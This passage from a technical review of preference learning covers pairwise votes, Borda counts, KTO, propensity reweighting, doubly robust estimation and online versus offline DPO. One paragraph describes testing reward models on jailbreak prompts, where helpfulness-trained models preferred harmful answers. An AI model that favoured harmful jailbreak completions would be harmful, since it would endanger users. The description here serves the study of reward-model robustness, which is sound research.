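Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that the share of people who prefer an answer is a poor measure of how much better it is. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model treats these as equally large improvements. They prove that no training method that uses only votes can always find the best language model. In their proof, one language model is better on a first prompt and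 another is better on a second. Two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more would cast identical votes on the answers but want different models.

To measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked them how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took 6–10% longer than voting alone. In one experiment, labellers gave both votes and amounts for three prompts, then said which of two complete models they preferred. A method trained on the amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a method trained on votes. The payments were hypothetical, but the amounts evidently carried information that the votes lacked. Both kinds of label compare two answers, so a paired design can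 record the strength of a preference. The amounts still don't show how good either answer is on its own, because they describe only the difference between the two.

### Pooling votes from people who disagree

Reward models usually combine votes from many people without knowing who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns in this case. If it has unlimited votes on pairs drawn uniformly at random, it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory:

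BC(A) = the average, over the other options, of the chance that A beats them

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model puts B first, even though a majority prefers A to B and to C. That may be a reasonable compromise, since 40% of users rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But B comes first only because of its comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first. If the company never showed B and C together, the reward model would put A first for the same users.

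Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average rating when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The two rankings can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot would learn from users' votes to mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes on every pair. Randomising the pairs doesn't solve this, because the theorem about Borda counts already assumes randomised pairs.

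Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated the effect of pooling on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some votes were for the more helpful answer and others for the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness votes and 25.1% for a model trained on both sets pooled. They then trained a model on the pooled votes that learned a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range where the votes conflicted. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range reduced the share to 13.4%, while accuracy in predicting helpfulness votes fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

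### When comparing beats scoring

Two ratings can be turned into a vote by checking which is higher, so ratings would contain everything that votes do and more if people made the same errors in both formats. Shah and colleagues tested whether they do, using seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. For each task, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to choose between two items. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the error rates.

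| Task | Error when choosing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% |

Choosing between two items was more accurate in six of the seven tasks. It also took less time in all seven, although each choice covered two items. But the first five tasks have correct answers and don't involve preferences. For the other two, taglines and search results, "error" means how often workers disagreed, and each format did better on one of them. The evidence that comparing reduces noise is therefore stronger for perception and knowledge than for preferences.

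A choice may be less noisy than a rating, but it also says less. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues analysed a model in which people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items, with normally distributed noise. Given enough judgements, the best achievable average squared error per item is

ratings: σ₁² × d/n

comparisons: k × σ₂² × d/n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the noise in each format, and k depends on how far apart the true scores are relative to the noise. Both errors contain the factor d/n, so collecting more judgements or adding items doesn't change which format is better. Comparisons win if k × σ₂² is less than σ₁².

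However, the theory gives only wide limits for k. Under the limits in an earlier version of the paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), k could be as high as 80 even in the most favourable case, so comparisons would be certain to do better only if ratings were about nine times as noisy as comparisons. The 2014 version therefore recommends a pilot that tries both formats on a few items with known answers.

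A pilot is useful because, in their data, the benefit of comparisons over ratings depended on the task. When they estimated the true values from five workers in each format, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities, from 0.330 to 0.168, and reduced it for piano notes from 0.508 to 0.444. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, ratings did about as well, with a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons.

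### Comparisons without Bradley–Terry, and across prompts

Someone who collects pairs doesn't have to fit a Bradley–Terry model to them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model used to pick the best answer only has to rank answers correctly, so the exact probabilities don't matter. They propose splitting each pair, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0, and training an ordinary classifier to predict each answer's label separately. The classifier's log-odds then serve as the score.

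They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, and made more mistakes when two answers had similar scores. To evaluate each new reward model, they had it choose the best of 500 answers and checked how highly the annotator model scored the choice. With 40,000 labelled pairs, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when more were. Human votes probably have an error rate above 10%, since the hired contractors in an earlier example agreed only 73% of the time. But the classifiers' success doesn't show that pairing is unnecessary, because every label they learned from recorded the result of a comparison.

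Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. To find out why, they generated ten answers per prompt and built one set of pairs from the two middle-ranked answers, which are very similar, and another from the best and the worst. Comparing across prompts helped greatly with the middle-ranked pairs but made little difference with the best and worst. Two answers drawn at random were about as close in score as the middle-ranked pair, so ordinary datasets may contain many uninformative comparisons.

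Comparisons across prompts would also link the prompts' separate zeros, putting answers to different questions on one scale. But the ease of the prompt would no longer cancel, although the rater's generosity still would. A person asked to choose between a good answer to a hard question and a perfect answer to a trivial one may not know what to reward. This problem didn't arise with the simulated annotator, which scores every answer on the same scale, so the gains might be smaller with people.

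### Learning from single labels

Single labels, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are cheaper than pairs and do say something about level, since two terrible answers can both get a thumbs-down. The best-known method for training on them is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. For each labelled answer, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to produce the answer than its original version was. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the original overall, and gives the answer a value:

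good answer: σ(β(r − z))

bad answer: σ(β(z − r))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β controls how quickly it levels off. Training raises these values, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Because the curve is flat at both ends, an answer whose label strongly contradicts what the model has learned has little influence. This limits the damage from wrong labels but can also make the model ignore difficult examples.

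Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. After training on the UltraFeedback dataset, the KTO model solved 53.5% of a set of maths word problems and the DPO model solved 40.0%. Trained on only one answer from each pair, half the data, the KTO model still solved 50.0%. On another dataset, KTO beat DPO with one answer per prompt and 72% less data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) later applied the method to diffusion language models, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applied it to programming. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a successor, BCO, that also learns from answers labelled good or bad.

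These results show that a training method doesn't need both answers in a pair. They are much weaker evidence on whether people need to see both, because the labels in both experiments came from preference data. An answer counted as good if it had beaten another answer to the same prompt, so the comparison had already removed the effect of an easy question. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, UltraFeedback's pairs were in turn made from ratings, by matching the top-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

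Labels that users volunteer one at a time don't involve such a comparison. KTO would not correct for differences between people or prompts, because it estimates a single reference point for a whole batch of examples. If lenient users mostly saw one kind of answer and strict users another, the method would learn to favour what the lenient users saw, which is the same mistake as reading the log naively in the opening example. Randomising what each user sees would prevent this, but the results would be noisier than with a paired design.

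The cleanest test of pairing would have the same people judge the same answers both one at a time and in pairs. Shah and colleagues used different workers for the two formats, though they assigned them at random. Whitfill and Slocum used the same labellers, but both of their formats were paired. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares the formats for the output of reward models in robotics. Its model's judgements correlated at 0.55 with human preferences when it compared two options and at 0.42 when it scored one. This suggests that comparing is easier for models too, but it doesn't show which human labels are better to train on.

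Comparisons and ratings can also be combined. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) is about finding the best few items in a large set, where one comparison is often uninformative because the winner may still be mediocre. Its method uses comparisons to link the items, so that a later rating of one item also changes the estimates for the others. A few ratings could then supply some of the information that comparisons lack about how good the items are, while similar items are ordered mostly by comparisons.

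## Correcting logged data by reweighting

An analyst can use a log recorded under one rule to estimate how a different rule would have performed, if they know how likely each record was to enter the log. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The assistant in the earlier example gave detailed answers to 90% of experts and 10% of novices, and its log made detailed answers look better even though both groups prefer short ones. In a log of 1,000 of its users, half of them experts, an analyst can estimate what the approval rate would be if everyone got a detailed answer by keeping only the users who got one and dividing each approval by the propensity.

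| | Got a detailed answer | Approved | Weight | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500 experts** | 450 | 360 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 400 |
| **500 novices** | 50 | 20 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 200 |

The weighted approvals come to 600 out of 1,000 users, which matches the true rate of 60%. For short answers, 42.5 out of 50 experts and 225 out of 450 novices approve on average. The same calculation gives 425 + 250 = 675, or 67.5%.

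To see why this works, let A be 1 if a user got a detailed answer and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if the user approved, and let p(x) be the propensity for users of type x. The estimate for n users is

(1/n) × Σ A × Y / p(x)

If a share p(x) of users of type x get a detailed answer, and a share g(x) of that type would approve of one, then a share p(x) × g(x) both get one and approve. Dividing by p(x) leaves g(x), and averaging g(x) over all users gives the approval rate for the whole population. Multiplying the two shares is valid only if there is no hidden confounding among users of the same type.

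An analyst who can't tell experts from novices can use only the overall propensity of 0.5. Every approval then gets a weight of 2, so the 380 approvals become 760. The estimate is 76%, the same misleading figure as in the raw log. Like splitting the data into groups, reweighting corrects only for differences in traits that the log records.

The method also works for rules that choose answers partly at random. If a new rule would give novices detailed answers 30% of the time, and the logging policy did so 10% of the time, each such answer in the log gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. In general, the weight is the probability of the answer under the new rule divided by its probability under the logging policy.

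### Variance, clipping and self-normalised weights

In the reweighted log, 50 novices represent 500. If five more of them had approved, the estimate would have risen by five points, compared with about half a point for five more experts. The estimate's standard error is 4.6 points. If the assistant had tossed a coin for each user, the simple average among the 500 who got detailed answers would have had a standard error of 2.2 points.

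Analysts often express this loss as an *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 5,556 = 180, so the 500 detailed answers are worth about as much as 180 equally weighted ones.

*Clipping* reduces the variance by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, the standard error for detailed answers falls to 2.6 points, but each novice counts for half as much as before, and the estimate for detailed answers drops to 50%. The estimate for short answers drops to 46.25%, because the cap also halves the weight of the experts who got them. Detailed answers look better again, as they did in the raw log. Any cap below about 6.7 reverses the ranking in this example, so an analyst should check whether the conclusion changes with the cap.

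*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of users. Suppose 60 novices happen to get detailed answers instead of the expected 50, and everyone who gets one approves. Plain weighting estimates an approval rate of 110%, because the weights add up to 1,100. Self-normalised weighting gives 100%. It introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and in the original example it lowers the standard error to about 3.9 points.

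*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used both techniques on logs from a language-model health coach. It capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The propensities were estimated by classifiers trained to predict which tool and style the coach would choose, so the correction could be no better than those classifiers.

### Doubly robust estimation

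Another way to fill in missing reactions is to predict them. An analyst can train an outcome model on the log, predict every user's reaction to a detailed answer, and average the predictions. The resulting estimate has low variance, but any error in the model carries over into it.

A doubly robust estimator starts with these predictions and uses reweighting to correct them. If ĝ(x) is the predicted approval rate and p̂(x) the estimated propensity, the estimate is

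(1/n) × Σ [ ĝ(x) + A × (Y − ĝ(x)) / p̂(x) ]

Suppose the model does not account for expertise and predicts 76% approval for everyone. For the 450 experts who got detailed answers, the prediction is 342 approvals and the log has 360, a surplus of 18. For the 50 novices who did, the prediction is 38 and the log has 20, a shortfall of 18. After weighting, the surplus is 20 and the shortfall is 180, so the correction is −160 approvals per 1,000 users, or −16 points. This lowers the estimate from 76% to the correct 60%.

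Suppose instead that the model correctly predicts 80% for experts and 40% for novices, but the analyst wrongly uses a propensity of 0.5 for everyone. The surpluses and shortfalls average zero in each group, so the wrong weights don't change the average correction, and the estimate is again 60%. If both the model and the propensities are wrong in these ways, the surplus and the shortfall cancel and the estimate stays at 76%.

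The bias is the average over users of a product, where p and g are the true values:

(p(x) / p̂(x) − 1) × (g(x) − ĝ(x))

The estimator is unbiased when either the propensities or the outcome model is correct, and its bias is small when the errors in both are small, as long as there is overlap and no hidden confounding. A hidden trait such as unrecorded expertise usually makes both wrong. A good outcome model also reduces the variance, though in this example only from 4.6 points to 3.6, because the estimate for novices still depends on 50 people.

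### Learning to rank from clicks

*Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (Oosterhuis, 2020) divides methods for learning from clicks into online methods, which randomise the results users see, and counterfactual methods, which model how users click and correct the log accordingly. Counterfactual learning to rank in its present form began with *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016). In that paper, the search engine may show everyone the same ranking, and the randomness comes from users, who notice some results and overlook others. The propensity of a click is therefore the probability that a user notices a result at the rank where the document appeared.

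The aim is to put relevant documents near the top, so the loss for a query is the sum of the ranks of its relevant documents. The log estimates this loss as

(1/n) × Σ over clicks of (rank in the new ranking) / (chance that users notice the old rank)

Suppose users always notice rank 1 and notice rank 10 one time in ten. In 100 searches where both documents are relevant, the first gets 100 clicks with a weight of 1, and the tenth gets about 10 clicks with a weight of 10, so the two count equally. A relevant document contributes its new rank divided by the propensity when the user notices it, and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is its new rank. The estimate uses only clicks, so nobody has to decide whether an unclicked document was irrelevant or overlooked. It also doesn't need repeated queries, unlike methods that estimate each document's relevance from many identical searches.

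Users sometimes click irrelevant results by mistake. Joachims and colleagues prove that these clicks bias the estimated loss but don't change which ranking system is best, as long as users who notice a result are more likely to click it if it is relevant and the error rates don't depend on rank.

The propensities came from a small randomised experiment. For seven days, a live search engine for scientific articles swapped its top result with the result at a random rank between 1 and 21. As with the swaps described earlier, comparing a document's click rates at two ranks gave the ratio of how often users notice each rank. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying all the propensities by a constant doesn't change which system has the lowest loss. The researchers smoothed the ratios using ordinary click rates, and the smallest was about 0.12. The training clicks came from 21 days of normal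 operation without swaps. The method still needs some randomisation, but much less than shuffling every page of results.

Joachims and colleagues tested the method by simulating clicks on a Yahoo dataset with human relevance labels, so that the right answer was known. Simulated users noticed the result at rank r with probability 1/r, and about a third of clicks landed on irrelevant documents. As the number of clicks grew, a ranker trained with weights approached the performance of one trained on all the human labels. The same ranker without weights hardly improved, because its errors came from bias. With few clicks, the unweighted ranker did better because the weights added variance, though clipping them recovered part of the difference.

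They also tested the method with wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did little harm, and the ranker still clearly beat the unweighted version. Underestimating them could be harmful because it inflates the largest weights. The simulated users followed the examination hypothesis exactly, which favoured the method.

In a harder test with real users, the researchers trained a weighted and an unweighted ranker on the article search engine's clicks. They compared rankers by interleaving, which mixes the results of two rankers into one list and checks which ranker's results get more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 queries against the engine's hand-tuned ranker, lost 48 and tied 83. Against the unweighted ranker, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006). The second comparison is more informative because both rankers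 learned from the same clicks and differed only in the correction, but it covers a few hundred queries on a specialised site.

### Language models and single randomised outcomes

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) applied reweighting to language models. They trained on individual texts, each with one reader's numerical response, rather than on comparisons between texts. Such data are still randomised when they come from crowdsourcing platforms, which usually assign texts to readers at random.

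The goal is a language model whose texts would get the highest average response from the whole population of readers. Write P_f(X) for the probability that the model produces text X, and P_R(X) for the probability that the experiment showed it. Their first method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), trains the model to maximise

(1/n) × Σ P_f(X) / P_R(X) × Y

where Y is the reader's response. This is inverse propensity weighting with the language model as the new rule. Training shifts probability towards texts that readers liked.

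The second method, DR-CPO, replaces Y in this sum with Y − ĝ(X), the gap between the real and the predicted response, and adds the average predicted response to new texts. Because the model changes during training, the new texts come from a fixed language model f₀, with weights P_f / P_f₀ to compensate. The method is doubly robust, meaning that its estimate of the average response is unbiased if either P_R or ĝ is correct. In a randomised experiment P_R is known, so ĝ can come from a large confounded dataset, such as ordinary ratings, without biasing the result. But in their experiments Lin and colleagues found it more practical to estimate P_R with a language model, which weakens this guarantee.

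They compared both methods with plain fine-tuning on the texts and with training on predicted responses alone, which resembles ordinary reward-model training. One dataset contained comments from Reddit and Gab that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful or not. The other came from an experiment in which people read short texts assembled from random passages about the Hong Kong protests, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong.

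On the hate-speech data, DR-CPO significantly beat plain fine-tuning and training on predictions, but its lead over CPO was not quite statistically significant. On the Hong Kong data, CPO beat DR-CPO and both baselines, and training on predictions did worse than plain fine-tuning. The responses there were hard to predict, so the outcome model probably added more noise than it removed. These results suggest that a doubly robust method is worth using when the outcome model predicts well, but may do worse than simple weighting otherwise.

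In a further test, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome model on negated Hong Kong responses, so that 60 became −60. This was meant to mimic extreme confounding, as when a celebrity's posts attract hostile readers. The weighted part of DR-CPO still used the true responses. Training on predictions alone did significantly worse than it had with a sound outcome model. DR-CPO improved, though the researchers don't explain why. The test shows that a randomised dataset can protect against a very bad outcome model, but not how the method copes with confounding when no randomised data are available.

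All these win rates come from GPT-4's judgements rather than those of human readers. To check GPT-4, the researchers collected 600 judgements from 30 people on 200 pairs of Hong Kong texts. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed with GPT-4 at 0.219 and with one another at 0.170. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a judge as another person, but people barely agreed with one another, so a win according to GPT-4 is weak evidence that real readers would respond as intended.

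### Doubly robust estimation for pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to comparisons. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answer to one from the reference model, which wrote both answers in each pair. A simple weighting estimate is half the average weight of the winning answers. An answer's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model. If the two models are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 50%, as it should be.

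This estimate is wrong if the reference probabilities are wrong, which can easily happen when the answers come from another company's model or from several models. The alternative is to predict the votes with a preference model such as Bradley–Terry, which fails if people's votes don't follow that model. The doubly robust version combines the two approaches, and its bias depends on the product of the errors in the reference probabilities and the preference model.

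Xu and colleagues tested this on generated film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences, so they knew the true answer was 68.1%. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference probabilities wrong by taking them from a model without the relevant fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was large and hardly shrank beyond 800 pairs. When either was correct, the error fell substantially as they added pairs, and when both were correct, it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

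They then trained language models to maximise the doubly robust estimate. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference model was known to be imperfect, GPT-4o preferred these models' summaries to those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model only matched DPO, while one with a more flexible preference model did best, so the quality of the preference model still matters even though the method is designed to tolerate a poor one.

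### Answers the logging policy never gave

Reweighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented in the data, but not for one that is missing. Suppose the assistant never gives novices detailed answers and treats experts as before. The weighted approvals for detailed answers then come only from experts, and the estimate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, instead of 60%. It is 20 points too low because it omits novices, who are half of users and would approve of detailed answers 40% of the time. Self-normalised weighting gives 80%, the approval rate among experts. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct either estimate.

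*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias of plain weighting always equals minus the average reward that the new rule would earn from options the logging policy never chose. In effect, the method gives those options a reward of zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the scale. If the assistant's engineers record approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, detailed answers score 40% and short ones 67.5%, so the engineers rightly choose short answers. If they record approval as 0 and disapproval as −1, detailed answers score −10% and short ones −32.5%, so they wrongly choose detailed answers, whose true score on this scale is −40%, against −32.5% for short ones.

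Sachdeva and colleagues examine three remedies:

- The new rule can avoid any option that the logging policy never chose. This makes the estimate unbiased, but the rule can never discover that a missing option is best, and the system must keep consulting the old policy to know what to avoid.
- A model can predict the missing rewards from similar cases. The result is then only as good as the predictions, and the log contains nothing to check them against.
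- The engineers can consider only rules that rarely choose missing options. In their experiments this worked particularly well and was cheap to compute.

Analysts also often drop the people for whom overlap fails. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population the estimate describes, which defeats the purpose if the people dropped are the ones of interest.

The problem is severe for text because long answers hardly ever appear twice. Even when the old model could have written an answer, the weights can be extreme. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new model is just 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 1/28,500.

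Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) show in *OTROPE* that when the old and new models differ a lot, nearly all the weights in a sample of ordinary size are close to zero, so the correction in a doubly robust estimate almost vanishes and the outcome model's errors remain. Their alternative matches answers by meaning and doesn't need the answers' probabilities. It converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then weights the old model's answers, which people have rated, so that as a group they lie as close as possible to the new model's answers. Language models score the new answers, and the method corrects the result using the weighted gaps between human and machine scores on the old answers.

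In simulations with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated examples, this method had the lowest error of those tested, and it kept its advantage as the two distributions became more different. It resembles the use of similar documents to learn about different ranks in a search engine, and it has a similar weakness. If the new model makes a kind of mistake unlike anything in the rated answers, no choice of weights will reveal it.

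Many chat logs don't contain the probabilities that exact weighting requires. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which trains a language model on logged conversations, therefore leaves this mismatch uncorrected. Lin and colleagues' experiments draw texts from a fixed collection, which gives every other text a probability of zero, so a language model that writes anything new violates the overlap condition. They work around this by estimating the probabilities with another language model, which makes them positive, but the collection still contains no reader responses to the new text.

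### Offline and online preference training

The direct solution to missing answers is to collect feedback on what the new model writes. In *offline* preference training, a model learns from a fixed set of votes, usually on answers from an earlier model. In *online* training, the model keeps generating new answers, which are scored by people or, more often, a reward model. Online training usually gives better results, perhaps partly because a fixed set of votes can lack answers the new model would write, which is the same problem that undermines reweighting.

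*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO, the most popular offline method, needs *global coverage* to guarantee finding the best model, which means that the answers in the dataset must come from a model that gives a reasonable probability to every answer any candidate model might write. Online reinforcement learning needs such coverage only for candidates that stay close to the original model, because it samples from the current model and penalises it for moving away from the original.

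DPO can go wrong when the dataset has no votes on some answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains only votes between A and B. DPO adjusts only the probability of A relative to B, so a model with the right ratio fits the votes perfectly even if it puts most of its probability on C and C is terrible. Sampling from the model would expose the drift towards C at once. In this analysis, the online method learns its reward model from the same offline votes as DPO, so its advantage comes from new samples, not new human feedback. Song and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO, and this version outperformed the original on summarisation and general chat.

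Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when the new samples also get new votes. Let C measure how poorly the original model covers the answers of the ideal one, and let ε be the error the engineers will accept. In the worst case, offline training needs a number of votes proportional to

C / ε²

Online training needs roughly the larger of

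R² / ε² and C × ln(R / ε)

where R limits how far the ideal model can be from the original. To make the error ten times smaller, offline training needs 100 times as many votes, all multiplied by C. Online training still needs 100 times as many in the first term, but that term doesn't contain C, and the second term grows only slowly. Each round of votes improves the model, and a better model writes answers that are more informative to vote on. The proof assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model is of a simple mathematical form, and that the first batch of votes is large enough to get started.

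The experiments agree with the theory. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. The original model won 32.0% of the time. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds of online training raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. On summarisation, the offline model stopped improving after one pass and then got worse, while the online model kept improving for longer. But in the summarisation experiment the offline model reused the pairs from the first round while the online model got new ones each round, so part of the gain could come from having more labels. A reward model provided all the preference labels, and language models judged the answers used to calculate win rates.

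Coverage probably does not fully explain the gap between online and offline training. In experiments at Google DeepMind, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap on its own. Offline training made models better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but worse at writing good answers. If missing data were the only cause, we would expect both abilities to suffer.

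Online training can also miss good answers that the model almost never writes, because those answers almost never get a vote. As *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) observes, it can only learn from what the model produces, so it mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the examples from the current model and half from a fixed selection of prompts and answers, chosen in advance so that the votes measure every relevant feature well. In their theoretical setting, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds of training. The fixed selection is in effect a designed experiment, which supplies the variation that a log would lack.

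If no new feedback can be collected, an offline method can be pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its estimates for answers the data cover poorly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that the data then need to cover only the best policy, whereas choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward requires much broader coverage. In practice, pessimism requires knowing how the logged answers were generated and how wrong the reward model could be. A cautious guess at the reward model's error may make the method too conservative to be useful.

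*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests measuring coverage before training, using the weights or the effective sample size. It recommends pessimistic training if the resulting coefficient is below about 30, and an additional off-policy evaluation before deployment if it is between 30 and 100. Above 100, it recommends reporting a range of possible values and either collecting more data or keeping the new policy closer to the old one. The assistant's original log, judged by its largest weight of 10, would fall below the threshold of 30, provided it recorded who was an expert.

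## Controlled experiments on how reward models generalise

Ordinary preference data can't show how well a reward model performs on unfamiliar cases, because nobody knows what people would have chosen. Several research groups have therefore built datasets in which they set the true preferences themselves, or have edited texts so that they know roughly what changed.

### Generalising through underlying features

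Because the positivity condition described earlier cannot hold for free text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a condition on features. Some features, such as the topic or the type of task, depend only on the prompt. Call these w. Others, such as accuracy, tone and length, depend on the answer, or on the answer and the prompt together. Call these z for one answer and z′ for the other. The theory then needs two assumptions:

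- *Latent sufficiency* means that the features include everything about the texts that affects how much people like them.
- *Latent positivity* means that every combination of w, z and z′ has some chance of appearing in the data.

If people's choices are also consistent and unconfounded, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | w, z, z′]

The left side is the same as in the earlier formula, but the right side is now the share of votes for the corresponding answer among all texts with the same features. If the only features that matter are whether the prompt asks for a summary, whether each answer is accurate and whether each answer is short, there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, and a few thousand votes could cover them all. A model that had learned these features could predict votes on texts that nobody has read yet.

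In practice, the model isn't given a list of features and has to infer them from the texts and votes. As with completeness and length earlier, votes cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and separating two that nearly always do takes many votes. For example, prompts about work tend to get formal answers, so a dataset may contain very few votes on informal answers to them.

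### When two good qualities go together

To measure the effect of correlated features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They made up the true preference:

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

The researchers labelled the answer with the higher reward as the winner of each pair and broke ties at random. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, which differed in how strongly an answer's lead in truthfulness was correlated with its lead in instruction-following. The reward models were small networks that used the language model Llama 3 8B to process the texts. They were trained on the texts and the winners, without the scores.

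The researchers tested each model on unseen pairs with the same correlation as its training data. They also tested it on conflicting pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| **0.3** | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| **0.6** | 67.8% | 59.7% |
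| **0.9** | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered the score by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on conflicting ones. An engineer who tested only on data from the same source would hardly have noticed the problem. Conflicting pairs are harder even at zero correlation, probably because the two answers' advantages partly cancel out, but the gap between the two tests grew from 4.8 to 9.8 points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the 0.6 row is closest to ordinary training.

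The reason is that an answer with both advantages wins whatever weights people give to the two qualities. Only conflicting pairs contain information about the weights. If the leads follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of informative pairs is 50% at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. A training set of 15,000 pairs would contain about 7,500 informative pairs at a correlation of 0 and about 2,200 at 0.9. More data would eventually help in these cases because every combination still occurs, but it would not help at a correlation of exactly 1.

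A formula generated every vote in this experiment, so differences between raters cannot explain the loss of accuracy. But real preferences are noisier than these votes and probably depend on more than two qualities, so the loss may be larger or smaller with human raters.

### When people's aims determine their prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. People who judged helpfulness had mostly written ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The original data therefore cannot show which answer someone who cares about helpfulness would choose when the prompt is meant to provoke harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for these mismatched cases, which made it possible to vary how strongly people's aims correlated with the type of prompt.

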